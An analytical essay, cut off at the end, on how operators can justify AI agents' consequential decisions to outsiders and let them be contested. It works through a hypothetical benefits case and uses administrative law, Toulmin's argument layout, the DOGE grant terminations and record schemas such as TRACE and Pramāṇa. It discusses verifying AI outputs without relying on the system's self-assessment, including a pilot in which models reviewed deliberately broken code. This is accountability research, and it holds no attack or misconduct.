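# Justifying and challenging the decisions of autonomous AI systems before they take effect

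## What it means to justify an automated decision to outsiders

An acting system is an AI system that proposes or carries out a consequential action, such as stopping a payment or deploying software. Its operator can usually see what it did and decide whether to trust it. But outsiders, including the people the action affects and the courts, auditors or regulators who might review it, did not build the system and see little of how it works. An accountability procedure sets out what the operator owes these outsiders.

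A procedure for justifying automated decisions to outsiders can set three requirements. First, the operator must give a justification that outsiders can trace to evidence and to stated premises, which are the statements of fact the decision relies on. Second, outsiders must have a fixed period to contest the action before anyone carries it out. Third, the support for the action must not rest on the system's self-assessment, meaning any statement by the system that its own action is correct, safe or authorised.

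Administrative law has long required officials to give reasons and hear objections, argument theory supplies ways of setting out reasons so that others can test them, and auditors and security engineers start by refusing to take the actor's word. No established doctrine combines these three approaches, and newer tools for AI also cover only parts of the problem. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) compares the closest existing formats for recording decisions. One of them, TRACE, is a schema for recording an AI agent's reasoning, with fields for claims, evidence and counter-arguments but none for how to challenge the decision. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users why they restricted content and how to seek redress, but the notice accompanies the restriction and does not delay it. Zhao and colleagues, whom Brandes cites, ask who wrote the records behind a claim about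 an agent, but leave open what the record of a single decision should contain. Brandes proposes a fuller record, made when the decision is taken, that states its facts, rule, authority, limits and route of challenge, but concedes that such a record creates no right to challenge the decision.

In a hypothetical case, a benefits office uses an AI agent to examine the last six months of claimants' bank data. In one tenant's account, the agent finds three undeclared monthly deposits of €400 from the same private sender. It classifies them as income and proposes to stop her housing payment from the first of next month. The deposits are repayments from her brother, to whom she lent €1,200 the year before. The agent's data doesn't show the loan because the money left her account before the six months began. If the office stops the payment, she can't cover her rent, but if it continues the payment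 and the agent was right, it will have to try to recover the money later.

### Public justification and accountability

Political philosophers have a demanding standard for decisions of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* gives the principle that a coercive law is justified only if each member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. A reason is sufficient when some considerations favour it and none defeat it. John Rawls, the idea's foremost advocate, started from the observation that political power is always coercive. His successors disagree about which reasons count. Consensus theorists want reasons that everyone could share, or at least assess by common standards, while convergence theorists such as Gerald Gaus let people endorse a law on different grounds. Most also idealise, asking what people would have reason to accept if they were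 better informed.

The standard fits a benefits office badly if adopted whole. It applies to constitutions or laws, and the tenant may well agree with the law that people should declare their income. She objects to one application of it. The standard also does not require anyone to state the reasons, which she needs the office to do. For a procedure, then, public justification has a narrower meaning: giving those affected and outside reviewers reasons they can assess without taking the decision-maker's word. The philosophical idea that a reason holds only as long as nothing defeats it still applies. A defeater is a fact or argument, such as the brother's loan, that would remove the support for a decision if true.

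Written reasons do little for the tenant if nobody has to listen to her reply. The most widely used definition of accountability, from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), centres on that listener. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body that hears the account. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of sanctions because it separates being held to account from giving out information with no commitment. He also distinguishes accountability from transparency. If the office published its agent's source code, that would be transparency, but no particular body would have to examine the code and the tenant would have nobody to complain to.

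A decision can pass through so many people that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. An AI agent adds a vendor and a piece of software to those involved. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, ask what it would take for software agents to give and demand accounts themselves, but this research offers little help to someone facing arrears. Bovens describes a cruder remedy, in which the forum holds the organisation answerable as a single actor and leaves it to sort out the blame internally. The office must then justify the proposal, whichever component produced it.

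Bovens's definition does not extend to the second demand, because he calls accountability retrospective by nature. Cranefield and Oren report the same feature as part of a minimal consensus in the literature, and *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also places accountability basically after the event. For the tenant, that would be after the rent has been missed. Bovens does leave some room for earlier scrutiny. A parliamentary committee may require ministers to justify their position before they travel to a European council, and he counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision among the possible consequences. He distinguishes ordinary consultation from accountability because consultation lacks justification, judgement and consequences. A challenge period before execution has all three if a body that can stop the action hears the challenges, so it is better understood as accountability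 moved forward in time than as consultation.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Much of the technical work on making AI answerable has aimed to explain how an output arose, whereas justifying an output means showing why it is acceptable. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, matches this difference to an older one in the philosophy of science, between how someone arrives at a result and why others should accept it. The EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Górski, writing about credit scoring, argues that lawyers should read rights to explanation broadly enough to include a legal justification.

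Two common techniques show why he thinks the technical sort is not enough. A feature-importance method assigns each input a weight in the result, so the tenant might learn that the deposits made up 70 per cent of her risk score. A counterfactual method identifies a change in the inputs that would have reversed the result, so she might learn that the payment would have continued if the monthly deposits had stayed under €300. Both statements could be accurate without showing her which rule the office thinks she broke. She could act on the counterfactual by asking her brother for smaller instalments, which would change the software's result but has nothing to do with whether the money is income. Pamuk argues more generally in *Beyond Transparency* that people who receive a counterfactual can act on it or ignore it but cannot scrutinise it, so they take it "on authority".

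Justification alone is not enough. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines a justification as telling people why a decision is good, without necessarily describing how it was made. A justification can therefore be a post hoc rationalisation, a reason supplied afterwards that was not the basis for the decision. American courts reviewing government agencies treat such reasons with suspicion. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that a "mere justification" settles whether an act was permissible, but not whether the decision-maker followed a proper procedure and used proper evidence. People may need explanations most when the decision was unjustified.

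This seems right, and the housing case supports it. Even if the office could show that stopping payments to people with undeclared income is lawful and fair, the tenant would still need to know that the proposal rests only on six months of bank data, because that is how she would discover what the office has missed. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as one part of a justification, which is the most useful way to relate the two in practice. The tenant needs a true account of what the decision relied on and a reason why that was enough.

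A harder disagreement is over whether to justify whole systems or single decisions. Pamuk wants justifications for whole systems, by standards settled through politics, so that citizens can contest how a system distributes benefits and burdens. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, also define a justification by the norms and values behind a system's deployment, and distinguish it from generated text that rationalises a single output. Pamuk's leading example is the "Catch and Revoke" policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025, under which an AI tool searched foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. Pamuk cites press reports of 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. The students saw neither evidence nor grounds, so they could not contest the revocations,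 and the public could not contest the policy because the government did not disclose how it used the tool. A system-level justification would have given critics stated reasons to dispute. In the benefits office, it would help a tenants' association that objects to the scanning of bank accounts, but it would not show the tenant that the agent had misread three deposits.

### The housing decision as an argument

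To test a particular decision, outsiders need to see its parts. The usual scheme for separating them comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Toulmin thought that logicians' habit of sorting every argument into premises and a conclusion hid differences that lawyers observe daily. In his scheme, someone makes a claim, and a sceptic asks, "What have you got to go on?" The speaker answers with facts, which Toulmin calls data and which are the premises of a decision in the sense used above. The sceptic may accept all of them and still ask, "How do you get there?" More facts won't answer that question, so the speaker must give a warrant, the rule or principle that licenses the step from the facts to the claim. Toulmin compares the distinction between data and warrants to the one that courts draw between questions of fact and questions of law.

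*The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) describes the three remaining parts of Toulmin's layout. Backing shows why the warrant holds. A qualifier gives the strength of the conclusion ("presumably", "necessarily"). A rebuttal specifies the exceptional circumstances in which the warrant would not apply.

| Part | Toulmin's example | The housing payment |
|---|---|---|
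| Claim | Harry is a British subject | The office should stop the tenant's housing payment |
| Data | Harry was born in Bermuda | Three deposits of €400 reached her account, and she declared none of them |
| Warrant | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject | A claimant with undeclared income loses the housing payment |
| Backing | The nationality statutes | The benefit regulations |
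| Qualifier | Presumably | Presumably, on six months of bank data |
| Rebuttal | His parents were aliens, or he has become an American | The money was not income: a repaid loan, say, or a transfer from her own savings |

Set out like this, the agent's argument has a gap between its data, which are about deposits, and its warrant, which is about income. In Toulmin's model, when a challenger disputes the facts, the speaker must first win a preliminary argument about them. Here that argument would run from "three equal deposits arrived from one private sender" to "she had income", on a warrant such as "regular deposits from a private person may be taken as income". This warrant is weak because the regulations do not obviously back it, and a different warrant would lead from the same deposits to a different conclusion. Equal monthly sums from a brother, for example, look much like repayments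 of a debt. ICAR's *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)*, a reference entry from a French research laboratory, makes the same point about Harry, whose birth in Bermuda could equally support the claim that he knows how to behave in a humid climate.

Once the missing step is written out, the tenant knows how to respond. She doesn't dispute the deposits or the regulations, so she can just produce last year's bank statement, which shows a €1,200 payment in the opposite direction.

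Now suppose the office writes to her only that "the system flagged it". This may be true, but she can't test it, because it reports an event inside the office's software and she has no document or witness that could contradict it. It also contains no warrant, because it states no rule that connects the flag to the claim. The office would need to add one, roughly that when the system flags an account, one may conclude that the claimant has undeclared income. That rule would itself need backing, such as a count of how often past flags on similar accounts proved correct.

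An office might cite the system's success rate as its justification. People accept readings from instruments they do not understand, but they often know what is being measured. In one of Toulmin's examples, two policemen time a driver at 45 miles an hour in a built-up area, and the driver knows both what they measured and what the limit was. The tenant does not know what a flag measures or what would trigger it. A good success rate would also support only a qualifier, a "probably", about accounts in general, and the argument would include nothing about her loan. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) doubts that accuracy would be enough to justify a decision. Abiri argues that people also ask whether those in power follow rules they recognise, give reasons they can follow, and allow them some way to challenge the result.

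It also wouldn't help for the agent to add that it had checked the account and was confident, because that self-assessment comes from the same source as the flag. Even a long, orderly summary by the agent could omit that it had looked at only six months of data. Brandes relies on a finding by Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the party under audit cannot show that nothing was left out. The bank's own statements can confirm the deposits and last year's loan without the agent's help, provided somebody asks for them before the payment stops.

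There are five competing views on how to justify an automated decision to outsiders. Administrative lawyers want the reasons given and recorded at the time of the decision. Argument theorists want a written argument that outsiders can check step by step. Auditors prefer evidence from other parties to the system's own reasons. Some designers would publish each decision and let it stand unless someone objects in time, while sceptics of these procedures would let the system act first and review its performance as a whole. They disagree about how much weight the system's own account deserves, whether people challenge decisions and succeed, which actions should wait and for how long, and whether the checkers are independent.

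## Reasons given at the time, on a record: the administrative-law view

Administrative law governs how public bodies make decisions, and the judges who apply it face a difficulty much like the tenant's. Legislatures create agencies because legislators lack the expertise to set pollution limits or decide whether a drug is safe. The judges who review an agency's work usually lack that expertise too, and the agency may have drifted from its original purpose. Courts have mostly left the substance of decisions to the agency and checked its reasons, evidence and procedure. For example, a judge who couldn't design a car's safety equipment can still notice that the agency in charge never considered airbags.

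Supporters of this view think the same method would work on an autonomous AI system that outsiders can't understand. If the operator has to commit to its reasons and evidence when it decides, a reviewer can test the decision against them without understanding the software. American courts have developed the method in the most detail, over eighty years of cases.

### What American courts check

The rule that a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares while a plan to reorganise the company was before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC found no fraud, but it refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other holders. It based the refusal on what it took to be settled court rulings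 about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court read those rulings differently. The SEC's lawyers also argued that its long experience with reorganisations justified the restriction. The justices wouldn't consider this argument because the SEC had not based its decision on that ground.

The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience and the statute. The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. So a party that wins under *Chenery* may still get the same outcome, but the agency itself must adopt a reason and answer for it, instead of leaving its lawyers to find one afterwards.

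*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) established that courts should review an official's decision on the full record he had before him when he made it. Residents of Memphis challenged the transport secretary's approval of a six-lane motorway through a city park. A statute barred federal money for such a road unless there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative, and the secretary had never explained why he thought there was none. The government supplied reasons in affidavits written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court treated these as post hoc rationalisations and sent the case back for review on the original record. It also allowed the lower court to question officials if that record didn't explain enough.

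Two years later, in *Camp v. Pitts*, the Court reviewed a decision that came with only a very short explanation. The Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks, had refused an application to open one in South Carolina and had written little more than that the area did not need it. An appeals court ordered a fresh trial of the whole question. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that judges should look at the existing record and, if they need more, ask the agency to explain the reasons it had at the time. If the record can't support the decision, judges should send the matter back to the agency.

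Those cases concerned single decisions. When an American agency makes a general rule, it must usually publish a proposal, let anyone send in objections or evidence, consider them, and publish a statement of the rule's basis. This process, called notice and comment, provides a challenge window before the action, since the rule doesn't take effect until the agency has dealt with the comments.

An appeals court in New York decided in *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977) that public comment is of little use if the agency withholds its evidence. The Food and Drug Administration had set a minimum temperature and time for heating smoked fish, to prevent botulism. A processor of smoked whitefish objected that the treatment would ruin its product. The court refused to enforce the rule against the company, partly because the agency had not disclosed the scientific data it relied on,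 so nobody could criticise them. The agency had also not answered a comment that whitefish heated this way would be unsellable.

Courts cite *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) on the link between facts and decision. In 1977 the US road safety agency had ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts. In 1981 it withdrew the order, because most carmakers planned to fit automatic belts that drivers could detach, and it no longer expected these to save many lives. The Supreme Court pointed out that doubts about detachable belts were no reason to abandon airbags, which the agency had not discussed. In Toulmin's terms, the agency's data were only about belts, but its claim also covered airbags.

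*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) shows how strictly the Supreme Court still applies *Chenery*. In 2017 the department ended a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had been brought to the country as children, stating that the programme was unlawful. After a judge found this explanation insufficient, a new secretary issued a memorandum that added policy reasons. The Supreme Court held that an agency in this position can either elaborate on its original reasons or take a new decision, with new reasons, and go through the required procedure again. The secretary had left the 2017 decision in place, so the Court disregarded her new reasons and found the old ones inadequate.

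### A licence refused on an AI's opinion

EU law imposes a similar duty. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU requires EU institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts, and Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the duty to give reasons in the right to good administration.

In *Case 2*, Zußner and Wang (2026) and their fellow contributors consider how this duty and its national counterparts would apply to AI, using the same hypothetical for eleven legal systems. Ms Tramp applies for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program gives a negative opinion, and the local authority refuses the licence as contrary to the public interest, without giving any further reason. She sues, and the question is whether the authority can now have a human write the missing reasons.

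The contributor on EU law thinks the EU's Court of Justice would probably reject reasons composed after the decision. People need reasons to work out whether a decision is invalid and whether to challenge it, so reasons that arrive during the lawsuit come too late. EU courts don't expect an institution to cover every detail, but a bare reference to an unintelligible AI opinion would fail even this relaxed standard. The Chinese and American contributors would also exclude reasons composed afterwards. British courts normally let an authority clarify its reasons but not change them, though the British contributor can imagine a judge being pragmatic if the alternative were to order a vendor to reveal commercial secrets.

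Elsewhere the missing reasons would matter less to the outcome. If the authority gave adequate reasons during the case, a Dutch court could annul the refusal but leave its legal consequences in place, in which case Ms Tramp would win but still have no licence. In Austria the authority couldn't remedy the lack of reasons, but the court would have to decide the licence application itself.

The German answer deals most directly with AI. German law doesn't currently allow full automation of decisions that involve discretion, so the German contributors also ask what would happen if it did. An authority could give its reasons late, but only the reasons on which it had actually based the decision. If it had used a self-learning system, the authority would have to find out why the algorithm refused the licence and tell the court. Publishing the source code wouldn't be enough, because neither Ms Tramp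 nor the judge could work out the reasons from it. If the system was too opaque for anyone to find out, the court would order a new decision and forbid the authority to use the system in making it.

These are scholars' predictions, and the contributors on Germany and Estonia both note that no such case has come up there. The scholars widely agree that "the AI advised against it" is not a reason, but they disagree about what remedy the applicant would get by challenging a decision on that ground.

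### The housing payment under these rules

If the benefits office had to follow the American cases, it would tell the tenant that it had found three deposits of €400 in six months of bank data and counted them as income, and it would cite the regulation that made this a ground for stopping her payment. It would keep a decision record, together with the bank data and the agent's instructions and output. A letter that said only "the system flagged it" would fail for much the same reason as the refusal of the kiosk licence.

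If she then argued that the deposits repaid a loan, the office could not defend its decision in court by pointing out that she also had too much in savings, because that would be a new ground, as in *Chenery*. The office could say more about why it treats regular private payments as income, but to rely on her savings it would have to make a new decision and let her respond. Under *State Farm* it would also have to explain why it concluded that the deposits were income, and why it had not considered an alternative as ordinary as a repaid loan.

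Notice and comment would help people other than the tenant. If the office had to publish its rule about regular private deposits before using it, a tenants' association could object that families lend each other money. Following *Nova Scotia*, the office would also have to disclose the data it based the rule on, such as how often these deposits had turned out to be income.

But review on the record can also hurt her. The loan appears on a year-old bank statement that isn't in the office's file. A court that keeps to the existing record, as *Camp v. Pitts* requires, might never look at it. She needs a chance to put the statement in the file before the office decides, as the Supreme Court allowed American welfare recipients to do in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). And if she wins only because the reasons were poor, the decision goes back to the office, which may try again with better ones, as the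 agency did in *Chenery*, where the managers won in 1943 but lost in 1947.

### Carrying the rules over to AI

In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) makes the most direct attempt to apply this doctrine to AI. He expects people to delegate parts of AI governance to AI systems, and asks on what terms they should. He starts by observing that legislatures have already had to deal with delegates who know more than they do and may want something different. American law requires the legislature to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and courts then check that the agency gave its true reasons and considered the whole record, even where they can't judge whether its answer was correct. Caputo would apply the same requirements to AI systems, though he claims only that this would give "at least" a partial guarantee. He also thinks people might eventually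 get better assurance from AI than from officials, because researchers can inspect a model's internal workings and monitor the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

Caputo's main example is how AI companies set risk thresholds, which determine when a system needs a comprehensive evaluation of its dangers. Setting them well requires knowledge of fields from biology to cybersecurity. He suggests that an AI system could do the research and propose the threshold, provided that people gave it clear guidance and made it follow a set procedure. An accountable human might still have to accept or reject the proposal. Caputo isn't entirely settled on this, since earlier in the paper he names critical risk thresholds as something people might want to design themselves, or at least supervise closely.

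He would also require AI systems that make governance decisions to accept and answer public comments. He argues, in part, that people affected by a decision often know things the expert doesn't. The brother's loan is a small example of such knowledge.

Caputo calls his argument preliminary, offers no rules for deciding which tasks to delegate, and accepts that much of administrative law doesn't fit the problems of AI governance. The law he borrows from is also changing. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the long-standing practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes they administer, because it thought the practice gave agencies too much freedom. Caputo also doesn't discuss a gap in his example. The human who accepts or rejects the threshold is supposed to make the arrangement accountable, but may have only the AI system's reasons to judge it by.

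Lawyers worried about automated benefits decisions long before language models. According to Abiri's summary, the law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation upends the traditional safeguards, and that rules and decisions made in code need safeguards designed for them. One of her examples was Colorado's benefits system, where programmers had coded hundreds of rules that misstated the law. Nobody had a chance to comment on these rules because they were officially considered only software. Citron wanted such systems to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and the officials who hear appeals to explain how far they had relied on the computer.

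A workshop of officials, technology companies, academics and advocates discussed similar questions in January 2024. In the recommendations that followed, *Challenging the Machine*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) say that an agency should tell the public when it is considering automation and consult people while developers build the system, so that critics can find a general flaw before it harms thousands of individuals. The agency should later tell each person that an automated process played a part in their case, in enough detail for them to know what evidence they need to bring. Designers should choose techniques that these people or their representatives can understand. Some techniques may be incompatible with contesting a decision, and Landau and colleagues would not use them where people need to be able to do so. They also want every agency to make sure it can abandon a system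 that proves too hard to challenge, however much it has spent.

One of their requirements is particularly hard for language models to meet. A system must be able to reproduce a decision when it is challenged, giving the same output for the same inputs. An agency that relies on a commercial chatbot can't guarantee this, because the vendor may have replaced the model since the decision, and even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently. The agency could save the original answer as a record of what the model wrote, but it couldn't reliably rerun the tenant's case with the loan added to see whether the loan would have changed the result.

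### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

A federal court in New York has since ruled on a large set of government decisions that rested partly on a chatbot's answers. In April 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), set up by the Trump administration to cut spending, terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, writers and institutions. The judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), describes how DOGE chose which grants to terminate.

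The president had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH staff had rated their grants for that connection. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee with no background in the humanities, went back to the grants that staff had marked as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each one and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The whole answer had to be under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no and including an explanation. He didn't define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague read the grant applications.

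ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building codes. It also answered yes for a plan to digitise old medical books with movable paper flaps, on the ground that this meant "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". Fox copied the answers into the "DEI Rationale" column of the spreadsheets that DOGE used to choose which grants to terminate.

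The termination letters carried the name of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, who didn't know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He had asked DOGE to spare the grants whose rationale showed no link to DEI, but DOGE refused. Later, under oath, he agreed that some of the examples lawyers showed him mischaracterised the grant or gave no basis for ending it. This gives reason to doubt that Caputo's accountable human would work in practice. McDonald had the legal authority and the relevant knowledge, and he objected, but he didn't know where the reasons came from, and the people who knew weren't taking his advice.

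The grantees never saw the rationales. Their letters said that the grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and that exceptional circumstances made the usual notification impossible. The court nearly didn't see the rationales either, because the government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none of them mentioned AI or the criteria for choosing grants. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this record was incomplete and ordered the government to produce the rest. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and lawyers questioned Fox and his colleague under oath, which brought the prompt to light.

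In May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grantees. She held that the terminations violated the First Amendment by discriminating based on viewpoint, that they violated equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. Her judgment therefore doesn't establish that AI-written reasons are legally inadequate. She had used the rules about reasons earlier in the case, to obtain the real record. Without it, she wrote, the court couldn't tell whether the stated justifications reflected the actual decision.

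The government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon rejected this argument. *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, a report in The Spokesman-Review, says she compared it to a comedian's old line, "The devil made me do it". She wrote that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" (quoted in WTOP News, *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*, 2026). On that reasoning, a benefits office couldn't deny responsibility for its agent's classification of the deposits.

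McMahon suspended the terminations in July 2025, more than three months after they took effect, and issued her final order more than nine months later. The order required the government to withdraw the letters but not to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the case history in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. By then, one plaintiff had lost a research fellowship that depended on the money. The grantees waited this long even with the support of associations and law firms, whereas the tenant has only until the first of next month.

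### When a reason costs nothing to write

A requirement to give reasons used to discipline officials partly because it was hard to write a convincing reason for a bad decision. A language model can write an adequate-sounding reason for any outcome, and this is the main objection to relying on the doctrine for AI. McMahon came close to making this objection. She suspected that ChatGPT had produced grounds for termination because DOGE's repeated requests implied that it wanted them. She was guessing from the poor quality of the answers, and nobody tested the guess. But the poor quality also exposed the rationales as inadequate. Fox had asked for 120 characters from a one-paragraph description. If he had given a current model the full application and asked for two pages, McDonald might have found much less to object to.

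Administrative lawyers can reply that *Chenery* and *Regents* require the ground on which the agency really acted, not just a plausible one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a plausible reason because it wasn't the real one. The commerce secretary claimed that he wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting rights law. The Court compared this claim with the documents, concluded that it was a pretext, and insisted on "genuine justifications", a phrase that McMahon repeats. The German contributors to the kiosk study likewise ask for the true reasons behind an algorithm's refusal.

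A false premise is also easier to challenge than a false motive. The tenant can show that the deposits weren't income whether or not the agent relied on them, and however well the letter is written. A reason that commits the office to checkable facts is therefore useful to her even if a model produced it in a second.

To expose a pretext, though, someone needs evidence from outside the stated reason. In the grants case, that evidence included emails, a saved prompt, and two men who had to answer questions under oath. If an agent searched the accounts, picked out the tenant and drafted the letter by itself, there would be no one like Justin Fox to question. If the office then had only the agent's own account of why it chose her, a court could not compare the stated reason with the real one. The reply to the objection holds only if the office saved the agent's instructions, data and outputs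 when it decided, and if someone could check that the file was complete instead of relying on an assurance like the one the government gave McMahon about its 27 documents.

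## A written argument that outsiders can check step by step

Because reasons are easy to produce, argument theorists would have the office fill in a structured record instead of writing a letter. The record would have a separate field for each part of the argument, much as Toulmin's layout separates data from warrant. In a letter, an official or a language model can run facts, rules and assumptions together so smoothly that the reader doesn't notice when one is missing. With the record, the tenant or an auditor could point to the step that fails, and a computer could check some of the fields before the payment stops.

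### Three ways to attack an argument

An opponent can attack an argument's premises, its conclusion, or the step between them. Disputing a premise is called undermining the argument. The tenant would do this by showing that the deposits had gone into a neighbour's account.

A rebutting defeater is a reason for the opposite conclusion. Last year's bank statement, which shows the loan to her brother, is a reason to think the deposits weren't income.

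An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the premises and the conclusion without supporting the opposite conclusion. Suppose the agent classified the deposits as income partly because it found no loan that they could be repaying. It had only six months of data, so an older loan wouldn't have shown up. Its failure to find one is very weak evidence that there was none, though the gap in the data doesn't prove that there was a loan.

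The difference affects who can object. Only the tenant is likely to have last year's statement, but an auditor who doesn't know her could notice the six-month limit if the office recorded it.

Defeaters can themselves be defeated. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) summarises the usual rule for settling such exchanges, which comes from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. Under this rule, an argument stands if every argument that attacks it is defeated by another argument that stands. If the office discovered that the €1,200 had gone to a car dealer, not the brother, the tenant's rebuttal would fail and the office's argument would stand again.

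A verdict alone leaves all of this out. *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on computer-generated arguments, therefore requires a model to do more than judge whether a claim is justified. The model must also name the premise, rule or conclusion under attack and identify the defeater. If a counterattack on the defeater fails, the model must explain why the defeater survives. The tenant needs much the same information from the office.

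Engineers have written arguments of this kind, called assurance cases, for decades to show that a railway signal or an aircraft control system is safe enough to use. An assurance case starts with a broad claim about the system and divides it into narrower claims until each one rests on evidence, such as a test result. In some versions, reviewers attach specific doubts, called defeaters, to a claim, inference or piece of evidence. The developers must then answer with more evidence, weaken the claim, or leave the doubt visible in the case.

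A benefits office could write an assurance case for its agent. If a reviewer entered "six months of data can't show older loans" as a defeater, the office might request two years of data or have the agent ask claimants about private deposits. But as Brandes points out, developers write assurance cases about systems. The tenant would still need the office to write down its argument about her.

### TRACE: no lasting action without a record

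Chang and Chang designed the TRACE schema for AI agents. Its one operating rule is that an agent may not make any lasting change, such as carrying out a plan, until there is a record with a verdict. The record has fields for the claim, the premises, the warrants that connect the premises to the claim, the evidence, the defeaters, and a map of which arguments attack which. It also lists missing evidence and how to get it. The verdict can be to accept, qualify, revise, defer or reject the claim.

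One worked example is the argument that schools should fund music lessons to raise maths scores, because pupils who take music lessons do better in maths. Its hidden warrant is that the lessons cause the better scores. Once this is written down, a critic can object that well-off parents are more likely to pay for lessons and also to have children who do well in maths. In the finished record, the claim that these pupils score higher is provisionally accepted if the data support it. The causal claim is deferred until someone runs a randomised study or something close to one, and the recommendation to schools is rejected.

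Their other main example involves an action that is hard to reverse. In a simulated flood, a planner wants to send a rescue boat through a northern channel. A prediction service gives the plan a success value of 0.92, but it also reports that conditions are far outside its known range. The verdict is to defer, and the record lists a current view of the channel as the missing evidence and a drone flight as the way to get it. The drone finds debris, a new record marks the northern route as rejected, and the boat goes south. Chang and Chang made up the numbers to show how the fields work, so the example doesn't show that TRACE improves rescues.

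This kind of deferral would help the tenant more than any other part of the schema. A TRACE record could list the purpose of the deposits as missing and suggest asking the tenant about it. The office could still ignore the deferral, because a verdict in TRACE is only advice to whoever acts on the record. Chang and Chang insist, though, that nobody may treat an incomplete record as an acceptance.

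A language model would usually write much of the record, which is awkward for Chang and Chang because they argue that language models produce likely text and have no built-in machinery for reasoning. They reply that the model only proposes entries, and other checks test them. They don't assume that this works, and they list results that would count against their design. They write that the schema is "an archive, not an instrument" if an agent that has to use TRACE records makes as many mistakes as an identical agent that doesn't, but they have not yet run that experiment.

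### Pramāṇa: checking each claim against its source

Someone also has to check that the entries match their sources. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes that an agent attach a small signed record to each important claim, and that a fixed procedure check the claim against the source named in it. The name is a term from classical Indian philosophy for a means of valid knowledge, and the scheme sorts claims by how the agent came to know them:

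| Type of claim | How the procedure checks it | In the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Fetch the source record and compare the values | Three deposits of €400 reached the account |
| Citation | Fetch the source and look for the quoted words | The regulations stop payments to claimants with undeclared income |
| Inference | Apply the named rule to the stated premises again | Regular private deposits count as income, so she had income |
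| Analogy | Recalculate the similarity to a known case | Her account resembles earlier cases of undeclared income |

Each check ends in one of three results: verified, rejected or unverifiable. Checks of measurements and citations don't rely on a model's judgment, and anyone who repeats them on the same source gets the same result. Checks of inferences and analogies are repeatable only if ordinary software with fixed rules does them. If a commercial language model does them, the result may change between runs, and an auditor can only compare the new result with the saved one.

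In Kadaboina's example, an agent handling an insurance application reports the applicant's debts, credit score and claims history, cites the company's pricing policy, and infers that the applicant qualifies for a particular price. An examiner can recheck the data, the policy and the inference without trusting the agent.

The more common alternative is to have other models review the output, and Kadaboina ran a small pilot of this on computer code. A panel of three Anthropic models reviewed correct and deliberately broken solutions to 100 programming problems. By majority vote, the panel caught 98 per cent of the broken solutions but also flagged 27 per cent of the correct ones. The false alarm rate was 5 per cent on one set of problems and about 42 per cent on the other, partly because some of the supposedly correct solutions contained real bugs. The pilot gives a reason to prefer a simple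 comparison with the bank's data where one is possible, though Kadaboina says it doesn't validate Pramāṇa itself.

But the first three claims in the table's last column would all pass verification. The deposits did arrive, the regulations do contain those words, and the office's rule about regular deposits does classify them as "income". The tenant would still lose her housing payment over a repaid loan. Kadaboina accepts this limit. The procedure checks how the agent documented a decision and leaves the regulator to judge whether the rule was sensible.

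### Ten questions for a decision record

Brandes starts from four things an outsider should be able to do with only the record and the items it cites: explain the decision, see what others may and may not rely on it for, re-derive it, and challenge it. From these uses he derives ten questions that a record should answer, testing each by checking whether a reader could still do all four things if the record answered only the other nine. If the office left out where to send a challenge, for example, the tenant could follow the reasoning but wouldn't know where to send her bank statement.

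He doesn't claim these are the only ten questions possible. He wrote them with his own earlier record format in mind, and he calls the removal test an argument, not a proof.

In the housing case, a completed record might look like this:

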